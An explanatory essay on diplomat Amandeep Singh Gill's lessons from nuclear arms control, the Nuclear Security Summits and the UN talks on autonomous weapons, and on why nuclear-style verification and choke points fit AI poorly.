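# Amandeep Singh Gill on lessons from nuclear arms control for governing AI

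## Gill's disarmament career and his research on nuclear learning

Amandeep Singh Gill is an Indian diplomat and, since June 2022, the UN Secretary-General's technology envoy, a post that now covers digital and emerging technologies. He spent much of his earlier career on nuclear disarmament, wrote a doctorate and a book on nuclear diplomacy, and has drawn on that history in his writing about artificial intelligence. He thinks nuclear history shows how rivals learn to manage a dangerous technology, but that governments cannot copy nuclear treaties and inspections for AI.

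In a short 2019 essay, *Artificial Intelligence and International Security*, Gill asked whether AI in weapons would make states quicker to use force, upset strategic stability or set off new arms races. He thought the answers might come, as they did in the Cold War, from responsible doctrines, command and control, dialogue, agreed restraint and "a patient buildup of shared norms". He also thought the approach to arms control would have to change, because specialists usually aim for binding law and intrusive inspection, and he considered AI-enabled weapons a poor fit for either. The essay is about weapons, and most of his detailed arguments, which date from 2019 to 2021, deal with military and cyber uses, so they do not necessarily apply to AI in general.

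Arms control means agreed limits on weapons or their use, with or without disarmament. A norm is a shared standard of acceptable behaviour, which may be legally binding, political or technical. A confidence-building measure is a step, such as opening a hotline or sharing information, that lowers mistrust between rivals without limiting their weapons. Verification means checking, by inspection, declaration or monitoring, that parties keep an agreement. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, does much of this checking in the nuclear field. It inspects nuclear material and also promotes peaceful nuclear technology.

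Gill earned a degree in electronics and electrical communications from Panjab University in Chandigarh and joined India's diplomatic service in 1992, according to the introduction to Carnegie Council's podcast interview *Technology Governance and the Role of Multilateralism, with Amandeep Singh Gill* (2023). He headed the disarmament division of India's foreign ministry from 2013 to 2016. He then went to Geneva as ambassador to the Conference on Disarmament, the standing forum in which states negotiate disarmament treaties, and in 2017 and 2018 he also chaired the international talks on autonomous weapons. In the interview, he said that military and security issues were no longer part of his remit as UN envoy, although he also used a nuclear example, the sharing of devices that keep nuclear weapons safe. The 2019 essay carries a note that its views are his own, and it should not be read as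 UN policy.

Gill was disarmament ambassador for India, which has nuclear weapons but is outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. The treaty recognises as nuclear-weapon states only the five countries that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967. India first tested one in 1974, so it could join only by disarming. Gill's interest in other kinds of forum, and in standards of conduct that do not depend on which treaties a country has signed, is consistent with this background, though the background alone may not explain his opinions.

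Gill's interest in norms goes back at least to April 2009, when he wrote a working paper for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. *Taking the Path of Delegitimization to Nuclear Disarmament* compares the elimination of nuclear weapons to a mountain summit, with a "base camp" some way below it. At base camp some weapons remain, but the tradition of not using them has grown so much stronger that governments no longer regard their use, or the threat of it, as a legitimate instrument of national power. Two months later, according to the Graduate Institute's *Select Publications*, Gill co-authored a report on lowering the readiness of American and Russian arsenals, which again concerns how states handle their weapons more than how many they own.

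### Nye's idea of nuclear learning

Nuclear learning is the change in what governments believe and do about nuclear weapons as they gain experience and knowledge. The standard treatment is *Nuclear learning and U.S.–Soviet security regimes* (Nye, 1987), by the Harvard political scientist Joseph Nye, which Gill cites in the conclusion of his book. Nye complained that scholars explained relations between Washington and Moscow almost entirely by Realism, the theory that states act on power and fear, and used the ideas of learning and "regimes" only for economic subjects such as trade. A regime here is a set of principles, norms, rules and procedures that states come to expect of one another. Nye accepted that no overall regime governed the superpowers' security relationship, but argued that partial regimes had developed on particular issues and constrained both countries.

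The paper distinguishes simple from complex learning. In simple learning, a government uses new information to change its means but not its goals. One of Nye's notes describes a case that fits, in which the US Air Force watched the Soviets keep their rail-mobile missiles in garrison and decided that doing the same might be safe enough. In complex learning, a government recognises that its goals conflict with one another, or that its means defeat them, and reorders its priorities. For example, a state might stop seeking superiority because it has concluded that a frightened opponent is dangerous. Nye took the distinction from work on organisations by Chris Argyris and Donald Schön, who called the two kinds single-loop and double-loop learning.

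He found different degrees of learning in five areas: the destructive power of the weapons, the problem of controlling them, their spread to other states, the stability of the arms race, and the structure of deterrent forces. He also held that learning helps to build regimes, which in turn shape what governments go on to learn. The influence of regimes on learning matters for Gill because it makes the design of a forum worth studying.

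Nuclear learning is hard to attribute to a government because the people in it do not all learn the same thing. In his notes, Nye quotes a Soviet general who concluded in 1965 that there was "no more dangerous illusion" than thermonuclear war as a tool of politics, and a lieutenant colonel who warned that ruling out victory would lead to moral disarmament. A government may also change its conduct because power has shifted or different people hold office, without any new understanding. Nye himself refers readers to Colin Gray, a strategist who doubted that the Soviets had learned much.

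### The Nuclear Security Summits

Gill studied nuclear learning in multilateral forums, rather than between two superpowers, in both his doctorate at King's College London and his book *Nuclear Security Summits*, which came out in October 2019 with a 2020 copyright date. In the book, Gill (2019) examines how an obscure technical issue brought more world leaders to the United States than any event since the 1945 San Francisco conference, which drew up the UN Charter. The leaders came for the 2010 Washington summit, the first of four that President Barack Obama initiated. The others were held in Seoul in 2012, The Hague in 2014 and Washington in 2016. Gill had been India's "sherpa", the official who prepares a leader's part in a summit, and he drew on interviews with other practitioners and on primary documents.

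Nuclear security means preventing, detecting and responding to theft, sabotage and other malicious acts involving nuclear or radioactive material. The main fears are a crude bomb made from the highly enriched uranium that fuels some research reactors, radioactive material scattered in a city, and an attack on a reactor or fuel store. Gill distinguishes nuclear security from non-proliferation, which aims to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, and from arms control and disarmament. This distinction limits how widely his findings apply, because governments at the summits faced a common threat from terrorists and none had to give up weapons aimed at another participant.

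In *A History of the Idea of Nuclear Security*, the chapter covering 1945 to 2006, Gill describes an idea that advanced mostly after shocks. In the 1970s, after the attack on the Munich Olympics, officials talked only of "physical protection" of nuclear material. The Soviet collapse in 1991 made smuggled material and the spread of sensitive expertise a matter for international cooperation. The attacks of September 2001 were followed by a binding Security Council resolution, a convention on nuclear terrorism and a stronger convention on physical protection. American programmes, and joint ones with Russia, helped advance much of this work, and Gill compares their role to the way converging American and Soviet interests had consolidated non-proliferation in the 1960s. By the time Obama called the leaders together, the two biggest nuclear powers had been working on the problem for well over a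 decade.

Gill judged whether the summits produced learning by assessing each against four measures, which Sethi (2020) lists in *Learning Lessons From the Nuclear Security Summit Process*, a review of the book. The measures are whether governments abandoned a position, whether they compromised or adjusted their policy, whether new ideas and a shared understanding developed, and whether governments put the compromises into practice. An outsider can observe most of these, an advantage over Nye's scheme, which requires knowing a government's real goals. However, the measures do not distinguish a government that changed its mind from one that gave way to pressure.

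Gill recounts in *The 2010 Nuclear Security Summit at Washington* that many participants arrived at the first summit sceptical or even suspicious of American intentions. They nevertheless agreed to minimise the use of highly enriched uranium in research reactors and to return the spent fuel to its suppliers. Projects that had lingered for years, including a US–Russian agreement on disposing of plutonium, were suddenly completed. These completions look like the effect of a deadline and need not involve any change of belief. The agreement on reactor fuel is better evidence of learning, because a much wider group accepted what had been a practice of the United States and the G8.

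In the book's *Conclusion*, Gill explains why the forum worked by considering what would have happened without it. The IAEA's General Conference had a nuclear security resolution whose rationale went back to 1977, and experts could have kept building understanding there slowly, at the level of the least common denominator. Instead, the summits were held every two years, and participants had to bring new proposals to each one. Countries arrived with "house gifts", meaning national accomplishments such as removing dangerous material from a disused facility. In a passage that Sethi quotes, Gill credits faster learning to "the expectation of what to bring to the table at the next summit".

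He also thinks it mattered who took part. The summits involved whole governments, whereas a technical meeting would have involved one ministry, and they made leaders deal with technical detail. At The Hague, leaders worked through a scenario about a lost radioactive device, which Gill thinks strengthened their emotional connection with the subject (*The 2014 Nuclear Security Summit at The Hague*). The sherpa teams mixed experts from several disciplines, and their meetings were informal, with little hierarchy. Gill has since similarly told Carnegie Council that the biggest lesson from chairing the autonomous weapons talks was the need to work across disciplines, because an engineer like him tends to see only the technical side.

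The summits also used "gift baskets", joint pledges that let groups of willing states go beyond what everyone present would accept. In 2014, 35 countries used one to sign up to higher standards of nuclear security. Gill calls the device double-edged. Other states used their own basket to steer the discussion towards nuclear disarmament, which the Americans had worked to keep off the agenda. Sethi credits the summits' success to this narrow focus on the security of civilian material and facilities.

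The last summit is the hardest to read optimistically. Russia, which had helped to build the idea of nuclear security since 1996, dropped out of the preparations. Small groups drafted ambitious plans for follow-up, but the sherpas renegotiated them "back to familiar common denominators", as Gill puts it in *Coming Full Circle*. Switzerland openly and the United States quietly led an attempt to make the summits' coverage more comprehensive, but it failed. A Nuclear Security Contact Group survived to keep the officials in touch. The Arms Control Association's *A New Era for Nuclear Security* (2016) noted that governments still disagreed about which priorities were most pressing and how to sustain the momentum.

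This leaves some doubt about why the summits succeeded. Sethi ties their success to cordial relations among the leaders of the day and to the convergence of American and Russian perceptions of the terrorist threat from roughly 2010 to 2015. Tobey (2016), in *Descending From the Summit*, likewise called the circumstances unusual, if not unique, though he expected innovations such as voluntary commitments and progress reports to endure. If they are right, good design helped governments that already wanted roughly the same thing, but it could not keep Russia involved once relations soured. Four summits are too few to separate the effects of design from those of political circumstances, and Gill was judging a process he had taken part in. A harsher review in Defence Journal (2022) found the book insufficiently impartial and criticized it for ignoring American nuclear supplies to strategic partners.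 The second criticism is partly about a subject the summits never took up, though insiders do tend to limit their histories to what their forum discussed.

Gill's sharpest comparison between forums is not in the book but in an article on cyber conflict and autonomous weapons, *The changing role of multilateral forums in regulating armed conflict* (Gill, 2021). He observed that practitioners in arms control and disarmament forums normally do not meet technologists or entrepreneurs. In a footnote, he adds that he did not see a single interaction with industry during negotiations at the Conference on Disarmament and discussions at the UN Disarmament Commission from 2010 to 2017. He contrasts this with the nuclear security summits, which took place outside the UN and where, by 2014, the Dutch hosts were pushing for the nuclear industry to have a bigger role in protecting its material. The autonomous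 weapons talks fell somewhere between, with companies appearing at side events in 2017 and 2018. This is one diplomat's recollection, but he was well placed to observe the lack of contact, which matters more for digital technology because private firms mostly build it.

Even so, the summits met too rarely and included too few countries to give him a complete model. The same article treats a year as a long time in digital technology and criticises forums that meet annually for a few days or weeks; the summits met every two years. According to the official Nuclear Security Summit website, nearly fifty heads of state attended the first meeting, equal to about a quarter of the UN's membership. Speaking as UN envoy in 2023, Gill told Carnegie Council that the slowness of universal forums was "a tradeoff that we must embrace", because like-minded conversations in small groups leave some people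 behind. The summits had instead traded broad membership for speed. A commentary from CSIS, a Washington research centre, suggests that the United States could have softened the sense of exclusion by giving the hosts in Seoul and The Hague more freedom to shape their own meetings.

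## Why nuclear-style verification does not carry over to AI

The summits dealt with nuclear material, which inspectors can weigh and measure. Gill doubts that inspectors would have anything similar to examine in AI.

### How inspectors account for nuclear material

A country that wants a nuclear weapon needs highly enriched uranium or plutonium. Natural uranium contains only about 0.7% uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction, and enrichment raises that share. A typical power reactor uses uranium enriched to 3.5 to 5%, while weapons-grade uranium usually contains 90% or more. Uranium's isotopes are so alike that separating them is difficult and expensive, which makes enrichment the main barrier to a uranium bomb, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Fissile Materials Basics*. Plutonium hardly occurs in nature. It forms when a reactor irradiates uranium fuel, and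 weapons programmes normally separate it from the used fuel by reprocessing, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. Enrichment and reprocessing are choke points because a bomb-maker needs at least one of them and outsiders can watch or block both.

States under full IAEA safeguards declare their nuclear material and give the agency design information for the facilities that handle it. The IAEA's *Verification and other safeguards activities* compares accounting for this material to a bank audit. Inspectors check a facility's books against the state's reports, then confirm that the material is there by counting items, weighing them, measuring their radiation and sending small samples to a laboratory. Between visits, the agency relies on seals, cameras and almost 300 unattended monitoring systems. Inspectors also take environmental samples, which can reveal traces of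 undeclared plutonium or highly enriched uranium.

To decide how often to inspect, the IAEA uses a "significant quantity", roughly the amount of material that might be enough to make a nuclear explosive. Its safeguards glossary sets this at 8 kg of plutonium or 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. The agency also estimates that a state with everything else ready would need 7 to 10 days to turn plutonium metal into bomb components, but one to three months if the plutonium were still in used fuel. These quantities are working conventions. Moore (2025), in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, points out that 8 kg is not the minimum for a bomb and that the US Department of Energy uses 4 kg. If the IAEA adopted the lower figure, it would have to inspect about twice as often, which makes any change a political matter for a chronically underfunded agency.

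This kind of accounting covers only what a state has declared. Afina and Lewis (2023), in *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI*, call the IAEA's safeguards extraordinarily successful, with the exception of Iraq in the late 1980s. In 1993 the agency began a programme to strengthen its checks on whether declarations were complete as well as correct, which led to a 1997 model agreement that gives inspectors more information and access. Hidden facilities are therefore an old nuclear problem that comes up again with AI.

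Gill does not compare plutonium with AI models, but the comparison shows why the bank audit does not work for software. If someone takes 8 kg of plutonium from a store, the next inventory should show 8 kg missing. A trained AI model is a file of numbers. If someone copies it, the copy works as well as the original, which stays where it was, so an inspector who checks the declared site finds nothing missing. The thief can then make a thousand more copies. Access logs might reveal the copying, but the operator keeps the logs.

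### Gill's list of differences

Gill's own list comes from the 2019 essay and the 2021 article, so it concerns military and cyber uses. In the article, he starts with what counts as a weapon. A battle tank is a weapon wherever it stands, but whether a digital tool is one depends on context. His example is malware, because police can use the same code to monitor people planning a terrorist attack. Arms controllers usually handle dual-use technology by separating the civilian version from the military one, such as a space launcher from a missile. He thinks this separation gives them little to act on in the digital case.

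Gill argues that digital technology has nothing like the two routes to fissile material, and no easily identifiable choke point such as the separation of plutonium from spent fuel. Developers can copy digital tools endlessly, repurpose them and combine them with physical systems. There is also no small, fixed group of possessors like the five nuclear-weapon states in the Non-Proliferation Treaty, because the cost of entry is low.

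AI weapons are also hard to count. Soviet and American negotiators could estimate each other's forces and write the numbers into treaties because they knew roughly what the weapons would do. Gill describes lethal autonomy less as a set of discrete, countable systems than as AI spreading through weapons in general, which makes it hard to tell when two countries are equal. In the later article, he makes the same point about cyber capabilities, whose effects depend so much on context that they are hard to estimate, let alone compare.

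Gill wrote in 2019 that verifying training data and algorithms poses "unique challenges" compared with verifying nuclear or chemical production. He did not elaborate, but Fujimoto and Benz (2026) explain the problem more fully in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but not the SS-25, which looked the same from outside. Inspectors told them apart by measuring neutrons, and trained experts on either side could check the result against an objective standard. No comparable measurement shows in advance that an AI system will cause harm. Interpretability researchers try to work out what a neural network is computing, but they do not yet have methods whose results all experts would accept.

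Gill also argues that private firms, which disarmament forums leave out, hold the intellectual property and employ the leading specialists in AI, even more than in the nuclear and space industries. He adds in a note that technology workers may get an early say despite this exclusion, and cites the dispute among Google employees over Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that uses AI to process drone footage. He also estimated that the technology shifts about every six months, too fast for rigid rules. That is a good argument against writing technical details into a treaty, but a weaker one against inspection itself, because negotiators could leave the details to an annex that experts revise.

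In the 2021 article, Gill extends the criticism to the forums themselves, with a table of seven features that fit digital technology badly:

| Feature of multilateral forums | Why it fits digital technology badly |
|---|---|
| Timing | Forums often meet once a year, treaties take many years to negotiate, and review conferences often come five years apart. |
| Agendas | Delegations negotiate fixed agendas, with technology under some broad heading, whereas the problems emerge from specific uses. |
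| Focus on states | Governments send diplomats, but private firms develop most of the technology, and several ministries share responsibility for regulating it. |
| Tangibility | Practitioners count and compare physical weapons. Digital tools can affect a conflict without being part of a weapon, and their impact may be mainly social and psychological. |
| Outcomes | Forums produce binding treaties or political reports. Voluntary standards and codes govern most digital technology, usually without intrusive verification. |
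| Disciplines | Each forum draws on specialists in one field. Technology developers, for their part, often know little about the security effects of their work. |
| Power | Major powers tend to set the norms and companies come second, although some platforms have more users than most countries have people. |

Most of these problems concern who negotiates and how often, and only the entries on tangibility and outcomes bear directly on verification. Even if a forum met monthly and invited every large AI company, its inspectors would not know how to examine a model.

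### False analogies, and where Gill still allows inspection

In the 2019 essay, Gill also warns that simply adding AI to existing talks on cyber security or arms control risks false analogies. A note gives two examples from his own experience, both about cyber conflict. One, which he calls a bane of discussions on cyber norms, comes up in the argument over whether existing international law applies to cyber conflict, in particular international humanitarian law, which limits how wars may be fought and protects civilians. According to the 2021 article, a UN group of government experts failed to reach consensus in 2017, chiefly over this question. By 2020 the United States wanted to work out how existing law applied, while Russia wanted a new legal instrument and rejected the automatic application of humanitarian law in peacetime. The autonomous weapons talks accepted humanitarian law with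 relative ease because their subject was armed conflict from the start. If diplomats had treated autonomous weapons as another cyber problem, they might have brought this dispute into those talks.

His other example is the use of nuclear stability as a model for cyberspace. Cold War models of stability assumed that each side could estimate the other's forces and would know who had attacked it. States seldom admit to cyber attacks, and a victim can sometimes reuse the attacker's code against the attacker, which is impossible with an exploded warhead. However, Gill makes a nuclear comparison himself at the end of the same essay, where he suggests that autonomous weapons could matter at least as much for international security as the nuclear revolution did.

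Gill prefers a mix of legal, political and technical norms, but he would keep intrusive verification "wherever the stakes for compliance are very high" and combine it with peer review and the sharing of practical experience. He does not say which uses of AI would qualify. This omission matters because people who want inspections for the most powerful models also think the stakes are very high.

In another note to the 2019 essay, Gill adds that AI could radically reduce the cost of traditional verification. Avellar and Grunewald (2026) give a modest example in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, suggesting that language models could automate much of the work of checking export documents. They also warn that a cheat could use AI to fake the video feed in a remote inspection, so it is not obvious whether inspectors or cheats would gain more from AI.

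### The dispute over computing power

In a footnote to the 2021 article, Gill allowed that research funding, certain datasets or computing capacity could theoretically be a choke point for lethal autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human intervention. But he found practical ways of preventing their military use "impossible to envision". Researchers have since made computing capacity central to their plans for verifying agreements on AI.

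Advanced AI chips are physical objects that very few companies can make. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, note that the Taiwanese company TSMC fabricates almost all advanced logic chips, that only three firms produce the high-bandwidth memory they need, and that only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced lithography machines. They think inspectors could therefore follow each new AI chip from the factory to a monitored data centre. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) treats this concentration as temporary, since Chinese firms have strong incentives to catch up, whereas Koopmanschap and Barten expect it to last for some years. While it lasts, the concentration is a fairly good counterexample to the claim that digital technology has no easily identifiable choke points.

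In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) divide verification into two tasks, checking that a state has used its declared computing power as it claims and checking that it has no undeclared computing power. These tasks resemble the IAEA's concern with whether declarations are correct and complete. The researchers propose six largely independent layers of verification. Three are technical: security features inside the chips, devices that intercept data passing between chips, and sensors that record things like power use. The other three are whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff and national intelligence.

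The technical layers could partly answer Gill's point about training data and algorithms by establishing which models, data and code a data centre had used while keeping them confidential. However, many of these technologies have yet to be built or stress-tested, and Baker and colleagues expect that states could get around the technical layers until there is substantial progress. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) addresses part of the problem by monitoring the connection between a data centre and the outside world instead of individual chips. Even if verification worked completely, it would not show which limits on computing power or test scores actually make AI safer, which Baker and colleagues treat as a separate question.

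Hidden computing power is the harder problem. Koopmanschap and Barten use figures from the research organisation Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Epoch AI could place only 15% of the total in specific facilities, though it looked only for large ones. Koopmanschap and Barten guess that a fuller search would still leave about a million chips unaccounted for.

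Large data centres are much easier for outsiders to detect than small ones. Satellites can reliably detect a data centre with the equivalent of 10,000 H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip, because it draws about 10 megawatts and needs large, distinctive cooling equipment. A cluster of 100 fits in a 12-metre container, and its cooling units are like those on ordinary commercial buildings. Yet one of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare sets its monitoring threshold at 16 H100s. As algorithms improve, a dangerous model will need less computing power, so negotiators would have to keep lowering the threshold. The IAEA, by contrast, still uses the figure for highly enriched uranium that it published in 1980.

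The United States restricts exports of advanced AI chips to China, but AI Frontiers cites reports of large-scale smuggling. Avellar and Grunewald describe a 2026 indictment of three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro, who allegedly conspired to smuggle chips to China. During an inspection, non-working replica servers with manufacturer's labels and serial-number stickers allegedly stood in for equipment that had already gone to China, while one defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm.

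Nuclear inspectors know this trick, and the IAEA's glossary lists dummy fuel assemblies among the ways of concealing a diversion. But they can measure the radiation from a fuel assembly, and chips emit none. Avellar and Grunewald therefore advise inspectors to check that the equipment runs and to look for tampered labels. They also suggest timing a chip's replies to trusted servers, because the delay helps locate the chip. They would have companies or accredited auditors do much of the checking, because the US agency that enforces the controls has a small budget and outdated technology. Smuggling past one country's export controls differs from cheating on an agreement, which would presumably let inspectors into both countries, but it does suggest that tracking chips only as far as the first buyer would not be enough.

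This research does not quite refute Gill's footnote, because he was writing about autonomous weapons. Baker and colleagues consider rules for projects that use thousands of chips for several months. A military laboratory training a small model to recognise targets would probably need far fewer chips, and could house them in a building that satellites would not pick out. The footnote has therefore held up better than the sentence it is attached to, in which Gill claimed that digital technologies in general lack easily identifiable choke points.

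### Critics and defenders of the nuclear analogy

Other critics apply the objection to AI as a whole. Afina and Lewis argue that IAEA-style safeguards would not work because nuclear materials leave measurable traces, while AI is intangible, has many uses and is increasingly open-source. A commentary in AI Frontiers adds a difference that is not on Gill's list. It argues that even an old, crude nuclear weapon transforms a country's position, whereas an AI system becomes more useful by degrees as its performance improves. If that is right, keeping a country a year behind in AI achieves much less than keeping it from its first bomb. The commentary concedes that superintelligence might give its creator a lasting lead, but calls the concept ambiguous and unproven.

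The most systematic defence of the analogy, Hatz's *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), accepts most of these differences. It reviewed 43 works that draw on nuclear history for lessons about AI, and found that many of their uses of the analogy do not require the two technologies to be closely similar. Some scholars borrow concepts, as Hendrycks and colleagues do when they adapt mutual assured destruction into "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", in which the threat of attacks on AI infrastructure deters any one state from seeking dominance through superintelligence. Others look for warnings in cases such as the Baruch Plan, which would have put atomic energy under international control after the Second World War, but which the Soviet Union saw as an attempt to cement American dominance. The same history can also make radical proposals easier to discuss, because governments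 once took similar ones seriously.

Hatz considers it useful to learn that a successful nuclear policy would fail for AI, and much of Gill's writing on verification makes this kind of point. The works she reviewed also support his caution about chips. Some treat computing power as the counterpart of uranium but acknowledge that chips are harder to detect and that nuclear technology has no direct parallel to the release of a trained model. Her sample cannot show how widely scholars accept the analogy, because she selected works that set out to learn from the nuclear case and excluded those that discussed the analogy without engaging enough with nuclear history or theory.

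The historian Elisabeth Röhrlich, in *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory*, questions the nuclear half of the comparison. She argues that most proliferation crises were about where to draw the line between peaceful and dangerous uses, although critics often say that nuclear technology has hard lines and AI has none. She adds that states adopted the instruments they could agree on rather than the most foolproof ones. This weakens Gill's contrast between weapons and tools that depend on context. An enrichment plant can make reactor fuel or bomb material, and Gill himself cites the IAEA's efforts to clear up ambiguities in Iran's enrichment programme. The gap between the American and IAEA figures for plutonium also fits Röhrlich's account. Still, once governments had settled on 8 kg, inspectors had a substance they could weigh. Governments could also settle on a number of chips, but that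 would not help an inspector find copies of a model that had already left the site.

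## Building norms and confidence before a treaty

Gill argues that governments can agree on norms for a weapon even if inspectors have no good way to examine it. His main evidence is the Geneva talks on lethal autonomous weapons that he chaired. He also wants rivals to tell each other more about military AI, as the Americans and Soviets sometimes did about nuclear weapons.

The debate began with a 2013 report by Christof Heyns, an independent human rights expert for the UN, who worried that nobody would be accountable when a machine chose its own targets. Several governments thought the subject belonged to arms control and the laws of war instead. In 2014 they moved it to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that restricts particular weapons, such as mines and blinding lasers, through separate protocols. Gill notes that these governments included the main possessors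 and users of armed drones. Still, the move had advantages, because states can add a protocol when a new weapon appears and the parties include the United States, China, Russia, Israel and India. The parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement.

After three years of informal meetings, the parties set up a formal Group of Governmental Experts, open to all of them. The group met for only five working days in 2017, when its session was cut short because some governments were behind on their payments, and for only ten days in 2018.

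### Agreement without a definition

In November 2017 the group agreed that international humanitarian law applies fully to the potential development and use of lethal autonomous weapons. Gill recounts that the Chinese delegate had concerns about mentioning this law but did not block the consensus. The agreement gave governments a common standard despite their other disagreements, though they had not settled whether existing law was enough. Gill put the remaining disagreements, including one over a pre-emptive ban, in a chair's summary so that they did not hold up the points of agreement.

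The definition of an autonomous weapon could easily have stopped the talks. Governments sometimes try to word a definition so that it exempts their own weapons, and Gill thinks some delegates had in mind the CCW's failed 2011 negotiations on cluster munitions. In April 2018 the group tried what he calls a "LEGO exercise". Delegations stacked up the attributes that a definition might need, without choosing among them or trying to draw an exact line between existing automated weapons and future autonomous ones. This also avoided excluding designs that nobody had thought of yet. However, it left unclear exactly which weapons a future rule would cover. States can accept that in a general principle, but a ban would need a clearer boundary.

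Much of the 2017 discussion was about "meaningful human control", a single test that a weapon would pass or fail. According to Gill, some delegations liked the idea because it offered a way to secure compliance with humanitarian law without negotiating new rules. Others disliked it for the same reason, and delegations interpreted it differently. At the April 2018 meeting, the group looked instead at what people do at each stage of a weapon's life, from the political decisions before development to the assessment after use. Gill calls these stages "touchpoints" for human involvement.

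The life-cycle approach addresses a weakness in the single test. An operator with two seconds to approve a target is formally in control, but the engineers who trained the system and the commander who decided where to send it may have had more influence on the outcome. Anja Kaspersen, who directed the UN's disarmament office in Geneva during the talks, told Carnegie Council that arms control usually concentrates on deployment, when it is too late to deal with many of the problems of AI. But if responsibility is spread over a dozen stages, each person can blame somebody else. The group endorsed accountability at every stage but left governments to work out how to achieve it.

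In August 2018 the group agreed on ten guiding principles:

- Humanitarian law applies to all weapons systems.
- Humans remain responsible for decisions on the use of weapons and cannot pass that responsibility to machines.
- States must ensure accountability, with a responsible chain of human command and control.
- States should review the legality of new weapons before they deploy them.
- Developers should consider safeguards against hacking, theft by terrorists and proliferation.
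- Developers should assess and reduce risks.
- States should consider using the technology to help them comply with the law.
- Policymakers should not treat the machines as if they were human.
- Policies should not hamper civilian research and use.
- The CCW is an appropriate forum for the subject.

The group added an eleventh principle in 2019, after Gill's time as chair. Under this principle, the interaction between people and machines should ensure that any use of the weapons complies with international law. How much interaction a weapon needs depends on where and how a military uses it and on what the weapon can do. The addition made the life-cycle approach a principle in its own right but set no minimum level of human involvement.

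The 2018 report also left four options open: a binding treaty with prohibitions and regulations, a political declaration on human control and accountability, a set of practical measures and best practices, and no further action because humanitarian law already applies. This allowed governments that disagreed about whether to ban the weapons to sign the same report.

### Standards, national rules and international norms

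Gill would build on the principles with three tiers of rules: standards that industry develops, regulations that governments adopt at home, and norms that states agree on internationally. He compares the tiers to sliding doors, because states can decide later how far each should extend. In cyber security, for example, companies would write most of the standards for robust software and for reporting vulnerabilities, with governments as observers. Norms for tracing attacks would be developed jointly, and governments would then put them into national law. Diplomats would continue to argue about how international law applies.

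For autonomous weapons, the main national tool is the weapons review, in which a government checks whether a new weapon can comply with humanitarian law. Gill wants states to agree on how to carry out these reviews and to rule out systems that fail them. He also wants an understanding on how people and AI systems should work together across the military. This would cover software that only advises commanders, since bad advice can widen a war even when the software controls no weapons. Finally, he proposes a regular discussion of the technology within the CCW, with a formal place for engineers and companies.

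Each government would carry out these understandings at home, without inspection. States would voluntarily describe their reviews and practices in Geneva, and Gill expects the resulting peer pressure to make them all more careful. He had seen similar pressure at the nuclear security summits, but there other countries could often confirm that a stock of uranium had been removed. Delegates in Geneva would find it much harder to judge another military's account of how it tests secret software.

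Software also changes after a review, so a review done before deployment may become outdated. Gill discussed such changes with Carnegie Council, using the example of a medical algorithm whose performance changes as it continues to learn, so that a regulator has to decide when to recertify it. He said the same was true of weapons, and that no international body does for them what the US Food and Drug Administration does for medicines.

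### Why rivals assume the worst

Gill's case for confidence-building starts with how little governments can see of each other's progress in AI. In his 2020 essay *A New Arms Race and Global Stability*, he points out that AI has no dramatic outward markers comparable to nuclear tests and missile launches, and that algorithms and training data are opaque. He thinks each country is guessing what the other is doing and probably overestimating its military intent and capability. As a result, both are likely to overreact in what they develop and deploy.

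This is plausible, but Gill does not offer much evidence that governments overestimate each other, and secrecy can also lead a country to underestimate a rival. Visible markers do not fully prevent overestimation either. In his 2019 essay, Gill compares the mood in Washington over Chinese AI with the Western crisis of confidence after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik. The whole world could see Sputnik, yet Americans later feared a "missile gap" that turned out not to exist.

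In a 2019 essay, Gill proposed a new set of informal dialogues, some between officials and outsiders and others among outsiders only. Participants would explain how their countries develop, test and use AI, and share good practice and cautionary experience. They might eventually work on common problems using data that they pooled or that a trusted third party held for them. Gill preferred to begin with civilian technology that militaries could repurpose, partly because companies did not want the public to associate them with "killer robots". He warned in the same essay against adding AI to existing talks, but by 2020 he was recommending that governments put autonomous weapons on the agendas of their existing disarmament and arms control dialogues. He may have decided that existing talks were better than none, since he was also complaining that the structures for arms control dialogue were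 withering away.

### Sharing the locks on nuclear weapons

Gill's favourite precedent is the permissive action link, a lock that prevents unauthorized use of a nuclear weapon. In a note to the 2019 essay, he cites Nye's story of how the idea was leaked to the Soviets in an informal dialogue to help spread good practice. He told Carnegie Council that the leak was deliberate, "because it benefited everyone", and that countries might likewise have an interest in telling others about their own duds and mishaps.

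Sharing locks for nuclear weapons made sense because a lock that stopped a rogue Soviet officer from firing a missile made an American president safer without making Soviet warheads more powerful. AI offers fewer cases this clear. A technique that stops a targeting system from mistaking a bus for a tank protects civilians, but it also makes the system a better weapon. A report of a failure might show an enemy how to cause another. Exchanges would probably work best for things like procedures for shutting a system down or protecting it from theft, which help both countries without making either side's weapons more effective.

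### Nuclear forces and the "gift of time"

Gill also asks nuclear-armed states to reach political understandings against combining AI-based decision support with their strategic systems, mainly nuclear weapons and their control systems. In the 2020 essay, he hoped that states would not combine them soon even without such understandings, because the people who run these forces prefer hardwired systems whose failure rates they can calculate.

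Keeping AI separate from nuclear command would not remove all the danger, as Gill's example of submarines shows. Nuclear powers rely on missile submarines to survive a first strike, and AI could make it easier to follow the submarines as they leave port. An AI system in an ordinary naval sensor network could therefore weaken deterrence without any connection to nuclear command. Gill suggests further understandings on uses of AI that might upset the balance between offence and defence. He recalls that the superpowers once banned nationwide missile defences by treaty, because a country that felt invulnerable might be tempted to strike first. But that treaty dealt with large interceptors and radars, whereas a navy could improve its tracking software without outsiders knowing.

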